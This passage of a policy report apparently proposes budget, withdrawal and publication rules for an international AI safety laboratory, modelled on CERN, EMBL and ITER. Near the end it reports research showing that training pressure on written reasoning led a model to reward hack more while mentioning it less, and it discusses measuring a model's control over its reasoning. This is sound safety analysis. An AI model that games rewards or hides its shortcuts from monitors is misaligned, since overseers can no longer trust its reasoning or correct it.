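Management then proposed a compromise in CERN's *Proposal for future arrangements for the indexation of the Member States’ Contributions* (2009). For 2010 to 2012, contributions would follow the index only within a "corridor" of 0 to 2 per cent a year. If the index rose by 5 per cent, contributions would rise by 2 per cent, and if it fell, they would stay the same. The 2 per cent cap matched the inflation target of European central banks, and the floor protected CERN from deflation.

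The corridor makes the bill predictable for finance ministries. CERN also gains, since a Council that has promised up to 2 per cent is less likely to refuse an increase altogether. But CERN would still use the full index for its spending, so after a few years of high inflation it would have a large budget shortfall.

The AI safety laboratory would have the same problem. Suppose its costs rise by 5 per cent a year for three years while contributions rise by 2 per cent. It would then need 1.158 billion dollars to buy what 1 billion used to buy, but the members would pay only 1.061 billion. The director would have to cut about 8 per cent of the programme.

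A corridor of 0 to 3 per cent would leave a smaller gap, and a clause could require the council to review the limit if inflation exceeded 3 per cent two years in a row. The index should follow salaries, electricity and building costs. The council should set the compute budget separately because chip prices move so differently.

### The Future Circular Collider

As of May 2026, CERN wanted to build a much larger machine, the Future Circular Collider (Feresin, 2026, *CERN’s next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe*). It would start by colliding electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, in a tunnel about 91 kilometres long. CERN's March 2025 feasibility study estimated the cost of this first stage at about 15 billion francs. A proton collider could later use the same tunnel, at a further cost.

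CERN's member states have not yet approved the Future Circular Collider, and CERN hopes for a decision around 2028. In December 2025 the group advising on Europe's strategy for particle physics recommended the collider as its first choice, with a scaled-down version as the fallback. CERN would pay for much of the collider from its normal budget over many years. But the cost of 15 billion Swiss francs equals about twelve years of its members' total contributions, so CERN also needs money from elsewhere.

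Germany has been the most openly doubtful of the large members. In 2024 an official from its research ministry said that the financing was too uncertain and that Germany could not increase its contribution. If members shared the whole cost on CERN's normal scale, Germany would owe about 3 billion francs.

Private donors have offered some help, according to a January Physics World report discussed in the forum thread *CERN accepts $1B in private cash towards Future Circular Collider* (zeristor, 2026). The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the businessmen John Elkann and Xavier Niel, and a fund set up by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. CERN had never before received private money for one of its main accelerators.

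The readers, who commented anonymously, disagreed about whether the collider is worth it. One argued that physicists built earlier machines to look for particles they had already predicted, such as the Higgs boson, and have no such target this time. Another replied that some important particles, such as the muon, came as a surprise. Physicists have the same argument, and it affects cost control because the council will find it hard to decide which parts of an expensive machine it could cut if nobody can say what result would count as success.

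The pledges come to about 800 million francs, a twentieth of the estimate. If the new collider overran by 18 per cent, as the LHC accelerator did, the extra cost would be 2.7 billion francs, more than three times the pledges. Donors usually promise a fixed sum, so a gift makes a project easier to approve but leaves the states with all the risk of an overrun.

The eight states could expect similar offers, since many potential donors to AI research made their money from technology companies. They should approve a building only if they could afford to finish it without the gift. Otherwise a donor could ask for favours, or pull out halfway and leave them with a larger bill or an unfinished building.

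### EMBL's multi-year budget

EMBL's member states agree on its work and funding together, for several years at a time. The current programme runs from 2022 to 2026, and each year's budget has to fit within the spending ceiling for the whole period.

Under this arrangement, the director has to work within a total set for the whole period. If a new microscope centre costs 5 million euros more than expected, the director can delay another purchase or leave some posts empty, but can't charge the members more. The members also can't easily cut the total partway through. New work can still start during the period if someone provides money for it, such as a research grant.

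EMBL has had no overrun like those of CERN and ITER, but its spending ceiling is only part of the reason. EMBL runs hundreds of projects at six sites, and few of them depend on each other, so a late database does not stop the X-ray beamlines from working. A ceiling would not have prevented ITER's overrun, because its council could not have met the limit by leaving out two of the reactor's nine modules.

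The laboratory could also stay under the ceiling by doing less research than it promised, and its accounts would show no overrun. The eight should therefore ask the director to report each year on what the laboratory has dropped or delayed, as well as what it has spent.

They should also allow the laboratory to carry unspent money from one year to the next. If a budget expires every December, managers have a reason to buy chips in a hurry in November, even if better ones will go on sale in March.

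### Controls for an AI safety laboratory

A secure building for private models would be the laboratory's riskiest purchase. Suppose its baseline budget is $200 million, plus $30 million for contingency, and the laboratory has spent $120 million halfway through the schedule. A report that covered only spending would show $80 million left and suggest that the project could still finish on budget.

CERN now uses a better method for large projects, called earned value, which it introduced for the LHC after Aymar's review. Managers compare the money spent with the baseline cost of the work completed. For example, a laboratory might plan a building with a baseline of $200 million and a contingency of $30 million. If it has spent $120 million on work that the baseline valued at $90 million, it has received 75 cents of planned work for each dollar spent. If that continues, the building will cost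 $200 million divided by 0.75, or about $267 million, which is $37 million more than the baseline and the contingency together.

The director could take the 37 million from the compute budget. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, researchers would lose 18.5 million chip-hours, an eighth of a year's supply. The council should have to approve this option because it looks painless despite this loss.

Some other controls would help:

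1. The council approves scope, schedule and cost in a single vote. ITER's council separated them in 2024.
2. The baseline includes staff and running costs, which CERN had kept apart from materials.
3. The council holds the contingency, at least 15 per cent for a building, and releases it in stages.
4. Outside reviewers estimate the remaining cost every year and report directly to the council.
5. If the forecast is more than 10 per cent over the baseline, the director must propose cuts. If it is more than 25 per cent over, the project stops unless two-thirds of the members vote to continue.

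The last rule resembles an American law on weapons programmes. If the cost of each weapon rises by 25 per cent over the current baseline, the Pentagon must justify the programme to Congress or end it. Few programmes end, because the Pentagon usually finds a justification. The eight's rule would work better, because the project would stop unless six of the eight voted to continue it.

The reviewers should also watch for early signs of trouble. If the project still uses an estimate based on an old schedule, or if the percentage of completed work falls, the real cost is probably higher than the official one. Missed milestones are another sign. Fusion for Energy reached 91 per cent of its milestones for 2025, its best year so far.

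Members could contribute in kind by lending engineers or offering time on chips, because the laboratory can use either without waiting for the other. They should pay cash for things that have to fit together, such as the building, its security systems and its main computer. The laboratory can then hire one contractor and hold it responsible for delays.

Many of the worst overruns at ITER and CERN came from building one machine, and the laboratory would avoid most of them.

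| Cause of overrun | Example | Would the laboratory face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts from different countries don't fit | ITER's module 6 | No, if it buys its own equipment |
| Nobody has made the component before | The LHC's magnets | Rarely, since it can buy standard chips |
| One late part holds up the rest | ITER's vessel sections | Mostly no, since researchers can start with the first batch of chips |
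| Design changes after the contracts | ITER's tungsten wall | Yes, for the secure building |
| Too little contingency | The LHC | Yes, for the secure building |
| Costs rise faster than contributions | CERN's index for 2009 | Yes, for salaries and electricity |

Replacing chips every few years would be a large but predictable cost that belongs in the baseline. Salaries are harder to predict because companies compete hard for people who can study frontier models. If the laboratory had 400 staff costing 250,000 dollars each and had to raise pay by 20 per cent to keep them, it would spend an extra 20 million dollars every year, more than half the building's overrun in the example.

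## Handling withdrawal, non-payment and exclusion

A laboratory can keep to its budget and still run short of money if a member leaves or stops paying. Two states have left CERN, and one of them came back. The United States left ITER while the reactor was still being designed, then returned. The eight states should agree on rules for such cases at the start, before any of them knows which will leave first.

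### What the treaties say about leaving

| | CERN | EMBL | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest notice | When the treaty is seven years old | Six years | Ten years |
| Exit takes effect | End of the next financial year | End of the next financial year | End of the next financial year |
| Who can't leave | Nobody | Nobody | The host, Europe |
| What a leaver still owes | Not stated | Not stated | Its construction share, and its decommissioning share if it leaves during operation |
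| Loss of vote | Arrears above the dues for this year and last | Arrears equal to the last two years' dues | No rule in the treaty |
| Removal for breaking obligations | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of all members | No rule in the treaty |
| Automatic closure | Fewer than five members | Fewer than three members | None |

The length of notice at CERN depends on when in the year a state gives it. A state that gave notice on 2 January 2030 and one that gave notice on 30 December 2030 would both leave at the end of 2031, so the first would give almost two years' notice and the second only one.

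The waiting periods run from the date each treaty took effect, so they no longer bind any member of CERN or EMBL. A state that joined CERN this year could give notice of withdrawal the next day. However, a minimum period of participation in a programme can still bind a member. CERN's Council sets this period by a two-thirds vote, and EMBL's council sets it unanimously. CERN's members can also withdraw from one programme and stay in the organisation, as long as they take part in at least one basic programme.

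ITER's rules are stricter because an unfinished reactor is useless and a used one is radioactive and has to be dismantled. The ITER Organization must build up a dismantling fund while the reactor is running, then hand the fund and the site to France. The ITER treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires a member that leaves while the reactor is running to still pay its share of the dismantling.

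ITER is also the worst placed to collect such a debt. Disputes between CERN's members go to the International Court of Justice unless the states concerned choose another method, and EMBL has much the same rule. ITER's members only have to consult each other and try mediation, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

### Arrears, removal and closure

CERN and EMBL both take away the vote of a state that falls about two years behind on its contributions. CERN's Council can let the state keep voting if two-thirds of all members accept that the cause was beyond the state's control. EMBL's agreement has no such exception. Two years is a long time to wait for money. If the United States owed the eight-member laboratory 250 million dollars a year, it could fall 500 million behind, half the laboratory's annual budget, before it lost its vote.

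Losing its vote may not change a government's mind either. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 2011 after the agency admitted Palestine. The US lost its vote there two years later and still did not pay.

The next step is removal, which at CERN and EMBL requires a two-thirds vote that the state has failed to fulfil its obligations under the treaty. In a laboratory with eight members, that would be six votes, so a state could block its removal with the support of two others. Because only treaty obligations count, CERN's members would struggle to remove a state for invading a neighbour if it paid on time and followed the organisation's rules.

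CERN's members can close the organisation at any time by agreement, and it closes automatically if fewer than five remain. Switzerland, as the host state, would then wind it up. Any surplus would go to the remaining members in proportion to everything they had paid since joining. They would cover any deficit in proportion to their contributions for that year. EMBL's rules are almost the same.

### Pensions and health cover

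Under these rules, states have a reason to avoid being among the last members, because those that left earlier have no stated duty to help cover a deficit. CERN's deficit could be large because it runs its own pension fund and health insurance. Its host states, France and Switzerland, leave it responsible for its staff's social protection. CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal* puts the liability at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health cover. Together, these equal about eight years of member states' contributions.

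In 1986 the Council committed CERN to paying the pensions that members of its pension fund had earned, until the last beneficiary's rights expire. It gave a similar guarantee for health cover in December 2022. In 2006 it agreed to pay off about 450 million francs that CERN had owed the pension fund since 1981.

It is less clear how much of this a departing state owes. CERN's management gave the Council a paper on the question in December 2012. The Staff Association, which represents those who would lose if the money ran out, draws on it to stress that the members' contributions must cover all the organisation's liabilities. On the 2026 contribution scale, Germany's share of 10 billion francs would be about 2 billion and Estonia's about 17 million.

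The convention itself doesn't mention an exit payment. If Germany left and the other members closed CERN a year later with the full 10 billion francs still to pay, Britain's share of the bill would rise from 1.5 billion to 1.9 billion. CERN could argue that Germany would still owe its share, because under general treaty law leaving does not cancel obligations that arose beforehand, a principle that the ITER treaty spells out. But CERN itself made the pension promise, and a government could argue that it only had to pay each year's contribution. No large contributor has ever left, so the question remains unsettled.

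### Yugoslavia and Spain

Yugoslavia had trouble paying its contributions to CERN. It warned the other members in May 1961 and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 29 September, according to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*. The convention had been in force for exactly seven years that day, the earliest point at which a member could give notice. Yugoslavia left three months later. Under the current text, in force since 1971, it would have had to stay for another year.

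Yugoslavia's withdrawal cost the other members little, because its share on the founding scale was about 2 per cent. Yugoslav physicists kept working at CERN, and CERN Courier's *Serbia set to join CERN as associate member state* (2012) mentions Serbian groups on experiments there in the 1980s and 1990s. Yugoslavia never rejoined, but some of its successor states joined. Serbia had to apply as a newcomer, first as an associate, and later became CERN's 23rd member state, according to HPCwire's *Serbia Joins CERN as Its 23rd Member State*.

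Spain's departure took longer and was messier. Spain joined in 1962. Its share was 4.21 per cent, or about 3 million of CERN's 70 million francs (Aguilar-Benitez 2023, *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain*). It soon asked for relief, and the Council cut its payments by 50 per cent in 1964, 35 per cent in 1965 and 20 per cent in 1966. Spain then asked for a further 35 per cent cut from 1967 onwards. The Finance Committee refused, according to CERN's *Spain quits*, but the Council allowed another 20 per cent for 1967 and 1968.

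In the summer of 1968 Spain asked CERN to halve its contribution for five years and said it would otherwise leave. It then asked CERN to suspend its notice of withdrawal while officials in Madrid looked for a way to stay. They didn't find one, and in June 1969 Spain confirmed that it had left at the end of 1968.

Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) attributes Spain's withdrawal to cost, since CERN's budget was rising to pay for a new accelerator. Aguilar-Benitez, a Spanish physicist who was starting his career at the time, adds that Spain's proposed site for the accelerator had not reached the shortlist, though he suspects that the failed bid was an excuse. CERN lost only about 3 per cent of its budget. The withdrawal did more damage in Spain, where three of the physicists who had been building up the national group left it and some doctoral students stayed abroad.

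Spain applied to rejoin CERN in February 1982, and its membership resumed in January 1983. The Council let it pay 30 per cent of its normal contribution at first and raised the share to 83 per cent over six years. CERN's budget was by then flat after adjusting for inflation, which made membership easier to afford.

Spain paid late in 1992 and 1993. In 1994 the Council accepted a plan that lowered Spain's payments by an average of 23 per cent over five years and required it to make up the difference by 1999. Spain paid late again in 2011 and 2012, and by November 2012 it owed 137 million francs. If its annual contribution was close to the 85 million that it paid in 2023, the debt was below the two-year limit and Spain would have kept its vote. Aguilar-Benitez concludes that his country "is not the most reliable partner".

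CERN still benefited from its patience with Spain, whose contribution for 2023 was 7.26 per cent of the total, more than its share when it first joined.

### Threats to leave

Austria nearly left CERN in 2009. On 7 May its science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed withdrawing and redirecting the 16 million euros a year to research grants and five smaller international projects. CERN received 70 per cent of the ministry's money for international co-operation in the natural sciences, and Austria supplied about 2 per cent of CERN's budget. Physicists protested, and more than 20,000 people signed a petition. On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, said his party's ministers would vote against the plan, which blocked it because cabinet decisions had to be unanimous. (Physics Today, *Austria averts CERN withdrawal*, 2009)

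An unofficial estimate of the cost of leaving also seems to have helped keep Austria in CERN. *Cable 09VIENNA600*, a leaked message from the US embassy in Vienna, reports critics' claim that withdrawal would cost Austria about 100 million euros, mainly for its share of the Large Hadron Collider and for pensions and health insurance. Leaving would have saved 16 million a year, so Austria would have needed about six years to break even. The embassy thought that the chancellor was late to realise this.

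Britain made a similar threat in the 1980s but stayed in CERN. The Scientist's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* reports that a government advisory board told the education and science secretary, Kenneth Baker, that it would have to recommend withdrawal at some point unless Britain's contribution fell substantially.

Most of these governments were short of money, and leaving was partly a way to bargain for a discount. Spain's early discounts delayed its exit by a few years but did not prevent it. A council that gives way each time also encourages other members to ask for discounts. CERN's rule on special circumstances handles hardship better, because the Council can set the conditions before any member applies.

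### The United States and ITER

The United States was one of ITER's four original partners, with Europe, Japan and Russia. According to the US National Academies, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to pull out in 1998. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) attributes the decision to the project's projected cost and its management. Because there was no ITER treaty yet, the country could leave without paying for construction.

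After the United States left ITER, the other three partners continued with a slightly less ambitious and much cheaper design. The estimate was about 5 billion dollars when the United States announced its return in January 2003, according to Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003). Losing a rich partner had forced a useful saving, but this was possible only because construction had not started.

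The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) lists the conditions that Congress set in a 2005 law for the United States' return to ITER. The United States must not pay for cost overruns on components made by other members, its companies must get at least a proportionate share of the high-technology work, and its researchers must have full access to the data. Congress also took 120 days to review the agreement that governments signed in November 2006, AIP (2006) reported.

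Since then the United States has stayed in ITER but paid unevenly. In 2023 prices, its spending on the project fell from 90 million dollars in 2007 to 37 million in 2008, after Congress cut a planned 160 million. It reached 255 million in 2014, dropped to 62 million in 2017 and recovered to 280 million in 2020.

For 2017, Congress gave ITER 50 million dollars of the 125 million the president had requested, and gave domestic fusion research 57 million more than he had requested, according to PPPL, the Princeton fusion laboratory. An international project has few voters in any congressional district. The United States made no cash payment to the ITER Organization in 2016 or 2017 and owed 65 million dollars for the two years, AIP found, but the treaty gave the other members no penalty to apply. In December 2017, ITER's director warned that the American cuts would delay the project (*Nuclear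 fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017), from the news agency AFP).

Congress has also come close to pulling the United States out of ITER again. While Barack Obama was president, a Senate bill ordered the country to withdraw and set aside 75 million dollars to close its contracts, according to Physics Today's *US will stay in ITER*. The House of Representatives wanted to give ITER 225 million, and the compromise kept the United States in. The Senate bill ordered the withdrawal even though the ITER treaty did not let any member give notice until October 2017, nine months after Obama left office.

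Leaving ITER now would save the United States less than it seems, at least on paper. The Congressional Research Service puts the total US bill at 6.5 billion dollars in 2023 prices, of which the country had paid about 2.9 billion by 2023. Most of the rest is for construction, which a member still owes after withdrawing. The clear saving would be the 13 per cent US share of operating costs after the reactor starts.

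### Russia at CERN and ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN and ITER responded very differently. Russia was an observer at CERN, with no vote and no assessed contribution. On 8 March the CERN Council suspended that status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes. On 25 March it stopped accepting new researchers from institutes in Russia and Belarus and suspended much of its work with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow (European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022)).

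CERN let its main agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024 instead of ending them early. That gave the experiments more than two years to replace Russian staff and take over their equipment. About 500 researchers lost their places, according to All About Industries' *CERN expels Russia*, although Russians employed by institutes elsewhere could continue.

Russia is a full member of ITER. *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) described Russian and European scientists still working side by side there in September 2026, although the European Union had cut most of its other research ties with Russia. The other members had little power to remove Russia, because the treaty has no removal clause and adding one would need Russia's consent. Europe could not withdraw either, because it is the host. Euronews also points to Europe's reliance on Russian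 expertise and technology. Russian factories make parts of the reactor that no other member was preparing to supply.

There is a case for ITER's decision to keep Russia as a member. Removing Russia would have been expensive for the other six members, delayed the project, and released Russia from paying its share. Fusion research also gives Russia no immediate military capability that it doesn't already have. But staff at an AI safety laboratory would handle private models and study how to make AI help with cyber-attacks, so members could not let a hostile government's researchers stay in the building while they waited for an agreement to expire.

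The Council of Europe, a human rights body, expelled Russia within three weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. Its statute allows it to remove a state that seriously violates human rights and the rule of law.

### If the United States left the laboratory

The United States, with its contribution capped at 25 per cent, would pay 250 million dollars of the laboratory's 1 billion dollar budget. If it left, the other seven members would have to pay a third more or accept a budget a quarter smaller.

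| State | Payment with the United States (million dollars) | Payment without it, same budget (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 158 | 210 |
| Japan | 147 | 196 |
| United Kingdom | 119 | 159 |
| France | 105 | 140 |
| Italy | 81 | 107 |
| Canada | 77 | 103 |
| South Korea | 63 | 84 |

If the seven other members kept their payments the same, the laboratory would have 750 million dollars. Taking the missing 250 million from compute alone would leave only 50 million of the 300 million it spends on chips each year, so the director would have to cut staff, outside projects and compute together. The cap on contributions makes the laboratory much easier to save. Without it, the United States would have paid 563 million, and the others would have to pay 2.3 times as much as before to fill the gap.

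A member could gain by leaving. Suppose again that each dollar the laboratory spends is worth 30 cents to every member. As a member, the United States pays 250 million dollars a year and gets 300 million in value, a net gain of 50 million. If it leaves and the others keep paying 750 million, it still gets 225 million in value without contributing, because the laboratory publishes most of its methods. Leaving would make it 175 million a year better off. The laboratory can reduce this gain by keeping some benefits for members, such as a fuller share of its compute.

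On the same assumption, the other seven should cover the whole gap. Germany would pay 21 cents of each extra dollar and get 30 cents of value, and the rest would do even better. But more states could follow. If Germany, Japan and Britain also left, France would pay 32 cents of each dollar for 30 cents of value, so it would want to leave. Those three departures would leave only four members, at which point CERN's rule would close the laboratory, while EMBL's would keep it open until two were left.

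A government that left might also cut the laboratory off from its companies' models, which could hurt more than the loss of money.

### An exit clause for the laboratory

The laboratory would have one secure building and a lot of short-lived equipment, so it does not need rules as strict as ITER's. Terms like these would suit it:

1. Founding members can't give notice in the first five years, and later members can't in their first three.
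2. Notice lasts two full years, and the state pays its normal contribution throughout.
3. A leaver pays its percentage of any loan still outstanding on the building, and nothing more.
4. Each member deposits a quarter of a year's contribution when it joins, and gets it back if it leaves without debts.
5. A state that is a year behind loses its vote, and its researchers compete for compute as non-members. Two-thirds of the other members can waive this if the cause is beyond its control.
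6. Two-thirds of the other members can suspend a state at once if it steals or leaks protected material, or attacks another member. They can remove it after a year, or if it falls two years behind.
7. A former member must return confidential material and keep its secrets.
8. A state that comes back pays the normal entry payment, without a discount.
9. The host can leave, but it must give four years' notice and let the laboratory stay until it has moved.
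10. Either side can take a dispute about money to binding arbitration.

The third term works only if the laboratory avoids long-term debts. It should pay into its employees' pension accounts as they work, instead of promising pensions that future members must fund. It should also sign no compute contract longer than two years. Every contract signed before a state gave notice would then end before the state left, avoiding disputes over who owes what. If the members borrowed 200 million dollars for the building and still owed 150 million, the United States would pay 37.5 million to leave.

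A newly elected government that has promised to withdraw would have to keep paying for two years. The United States would owe 500 million dollars over that time. Some legislatures would refuse to pay. Congress paid ITER late even while the country was still a member, and an arbitrator's ruling would not make it vote for the money. The members' deposits, each a quarter of a year's contribution, total 250 million dollars, enough to replace one of the two years of American payments. That would give the other seven members a year to decide whether to pay more or shrink the laboratory.

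A tougher clause would protect the laboratory better but might stop states from joining. Before the United States signed the ITER treaty, Congress insisted that the agreement clearly define what the country would pay, and it would probably object to a large or uncertain exit bill. The eight should therefore accept a weaker claim on states that leave in return for having everyone join at the start.

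The sixth term leaves the accused state out of the vote. Among eight members, five of the other seven could suspend it, while CERN's rule would require six. This makes removal a little easier to abuse, so the grounds should be few and written down. The guards at the secure building should also be able to withdraw a person's access without waiting for a vote.

Under the eighth term, a returning member gets no discount. CERN gave Spain one, which made sense for a country that had been poor. If the United States returned on Spain's terms, it would pay 75 million dollars in its first year instead of 250 million, and the other members would have a good reason to leave and come back too.

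Finally, the members should agree to decide in the seventh year whether to keep the laboratory open. EMBL's founders gave their council a similar choice. A two-thirds majority that also paid two-thirds of the budget could have ended the agreement after its first seven years, but the council let it continue indefinitely. A fixed date would let a dissatisfied government make its case to the other members for closing or changing the laboratory before it considered withdrawing on its own.

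## Publishing results that could be misused

The exit clause would require a former member to return confidential material and keep the laboratory's secrets. CERN has little need for such a rule because its treaty requires it to make its results public. An AI safety laboratory could not promise to publish everything, since some of its results would help people attack or misuse AI systems.

### What the treaties require

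Article II of the CERN convention bars work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. It sets no deadline for this and makes no exceptions. Under Article III, member states are to help people and technical information move between countries, but a state may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. This exception covers only information the state already has. France could refuse to tell CERN about its own reactor research, but it could not use the article to stop CERN from publishing a measurement.

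EMBL's founders copied the publication duty almost word for word, as the text of their agreement from EMBL (2020) shows.

ITER has looser rules on timing and stricter ones on use. Its treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows publication of scientific results to be delayed for "a reasonable period" so that inventors can protect their ideas. Members can then use those ideas under licence. The ITER Organization and its members may use the material, equipment and technology they generate or receive under the treaty only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass any of it to outsiders for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful ends. One reason for caution is tritium, which ITER will use as fuel and which some nuclear weapons also contain. France must follow the same rules after it takes over the site to dismantle it.

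ITER's members can still do what they like with technology they developed independently, and none has to share anything its own export-control laws forbid it to share. The council can also propose, by unanimous vote, that governments add ITER technology to international export-control lists.

The eight states could adopt CERN's ban on military work, but it would cover only the laboratory's own projects. Once staff published a method for testing AI agents, any army could use it. ITER's rule suits unpublished results that the laboratory shares with members, because members can agree to conditions before they receive anything. If the laboratory told the eight governments about a weakness in models that hospitals around the world use, an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit the weakness, as agencies sometimes do with flaws in ordinary software. The treaty should therefore allow governments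 to use unpublished results only to protect systems, and staff should tell the people who can fix a weakness before they tell governments.

### Why CERN's rule worked

CERN could promise to publish because its founders chose a subject with little direct military use. In the early 1950s governments guarded their work on reactors and bomb materials. CERN's convention confined it to high-energy particles and cosmic rays, and knowing the mass of a short-lived particle doesn't help anyone build a bomb. An AI safety laboratory can't choose a harmless subject, since its job includes finding out how models fail and whether they could help someone make a weapon.

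Biology is a closer comparison, because knowing how a virus spreads can help people make a vaccine or a weapon. Scientists call such research dual use. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, defines it broadly as beneficial research that people could also use for harm, accidentally release or maliciously target.

EMBL does not seem to have a public policy on dual-use research. The public documents it had listed by July 2024 include a 2021 policy on open science but nothing on misuse. EMBL's *Bioethics Services* describes an ethics review for research on humans, animals and the environment, not a review of how results could be misused. EMBL may deal with misuse internally, and some of its funders have their own rules. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* applies to all the research Wellcome funds, including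 AI methods, and covers the possible misuse of findings, data and publications. Wellcome supplies some of EMBL's competitive grants, so its policy applies to part of EMBL's research.

The best-known dispute over publishing dual-use biology began in 2011, when two research groups altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, had already drafted criteria for identifying worrying research and tools for communicating it responsibly (NSABB 2006). The board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published. Leaving out the details had proved impractical, partly because nobody had set up a way to share them with the health officials who needed them.

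The Dutch government also made the group in Rotterdam apply for an export licence before publishing. The Technical University of Denmark warns its researchers that European export rules count knowledge as technology, so they can cover papers as well as machines. The rules exempt basic research and information that is already public. A restricted report isn't public, so the eight would need to agree in advance that the laboratory can send such reports to members without a separate licence each time.

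Vague rules cause trouble too. In 2024 the United States broadened its policy on dangerous biological research, and many institutions were unsure which projects it covered. President Trump rescinded the policy in May 2025. The laboratory would do better with a short list of the outputs its rules cover and an example of each.

### Sorting the laboratory's results

| Output | Example | Main risk | Usual treatment |
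|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for understanding models | A way to detect from a model's internal activity that it is giving a false answer | Small in most cases | Publish |
| Training methods that also make models more capable | A way to make AI agents follow long instructions more reliably | Criminals' agents become more reliable too | Review, then usually publish |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Questions that check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | The questions and answers could guide an attacker | Publish the method and the scores, but not the questions |
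| Descriptions of unfixed weaknesses | A kind of request that gets past the safeguards of several models | Attackers could use it the same day | Tell the developers first and publish later |
| Model weights | A company's private model that the laboratory is studying | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards | Keep at the secure site |

The second row is the hardest to judge. Safety researchers helped to develop training on human ratings to get models to do what people want. Companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots, which attracted heavy investment in building stronger models. People still disagree about whether that made AI safer overall. The laboratory should consider whether a project would make AI safer overall before funding it, because a finished method is difficult to hold back. If a project would mainly make models stronger, companies will pay for it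 anyway.

Publishing test questions could also let a developer train its model to fail those particular questions while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place.

Model weights need the strictest rule because nobody can recall them once they are published. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between 1.7 and 3.4 million dollars to train, but only about 4 dollars an hour to run on rented chips. Anyone who obtains the weights of such a model avoids the training cost. The laboratory could usually publish the small models it trains for its own experiments, because they are much less of a worry.

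### Would a shared laboratory spread dangerous knowledge?

Ho and colleagues noted that researchers with access to a private model might copy its weights, train another model to imitate its answers, or learn enough about its design to build something similar. Each extra member state brings more people who could expose the model through theft or carelessness. A single leak would be enough, and the eight-state laboratory might have 400 staff and as many visitors.

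Seger and colleagues considered whether openness helps attackers more than defenders. They used five factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who had compared publishing in AI with publishing in fields such as software security.

| Question | Flaw in ordinary software | Weakness in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Probably | Less often, since access to the model's weights reveals much that they would otherwise miss |
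| Can readers use the knowledge? | Depends on the detail and their skill | The same, but a growing number of people have the skill |
| Will many people help to fix it? | Often | Fewer, because the research is slow and costly |
| Is there a good fix? | Usually a complete one | Usually a partial one |
| Will the fix reach users? | Often through automatic updates | Not if people have downloaded the model and prefer the old version |

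For software, openness is usually the better choice. For AI, Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publication would increasingly favour attackers as models improved. People have a reason to refuse a safety update that stops a model from doing something they want.

The argument concerns the release of whole models and is much weaker for most research papers. Anyone who has a model's weights can use them directly, while someone who reads a paper on interpretability still has to apply what it teaches. The argument is strong for weights and for unfixed weaknesses, but these would be a small part of the laboratory's output.

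The main argument for openness is that safety research is a public good, and secrecy keeps most countries from benefiting from it. Suppose that a dollar of research is worth 30 cents to each of the eight members and 5 cents to each of 60 other countries. The dollar then produces $5.40 of value if the laboratory publishes, but $2.40 if only members can read the results. Secrecy would also hurt the members, because their citizens use models from other countries, and those models would be less safe. Secret results are also harder to trust, since outside scientists can't repeat the experiments and find the mistakes.

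Governments would still be tempted to keep too much secret, because other states would have a stronger reason to join and pay if only members could see the best results. The laboratory can offer members other benefits, so it should restrict safety results only to prevent misuse.

### Google's finding about written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this reasoning to look for cheating. Developers worry about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A natural response is to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

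Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives evidence that putting training pressure on a model's written reasoning backfires. It examines a small training run, not part of any product, in which this had happened. According to the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, signs of reward hacking rose by 26 per cent during training, while the language associated with it fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

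If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions.

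Every developer can use this finding to check its own training, and some need to. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company. A malicious developer could use the finding to teach a model to hide its cheating, but only if it already controlled the model's training. Publication therefore did far more good than harm.

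Public tests help in a similar way. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence. Outsiders didn't know this when Google released the model, because CoTControl, the test that measures this ability, did not yet exist.

### Designs between openness and secrecy

The simplest design is to publish by default and have a review board look only at results in risky categories. Anyone who wants to restrict a paper then has to justify doing so. A board that had to approve everything would delay papers, and good researchers, who need publications for their careers, would go elsewhere.

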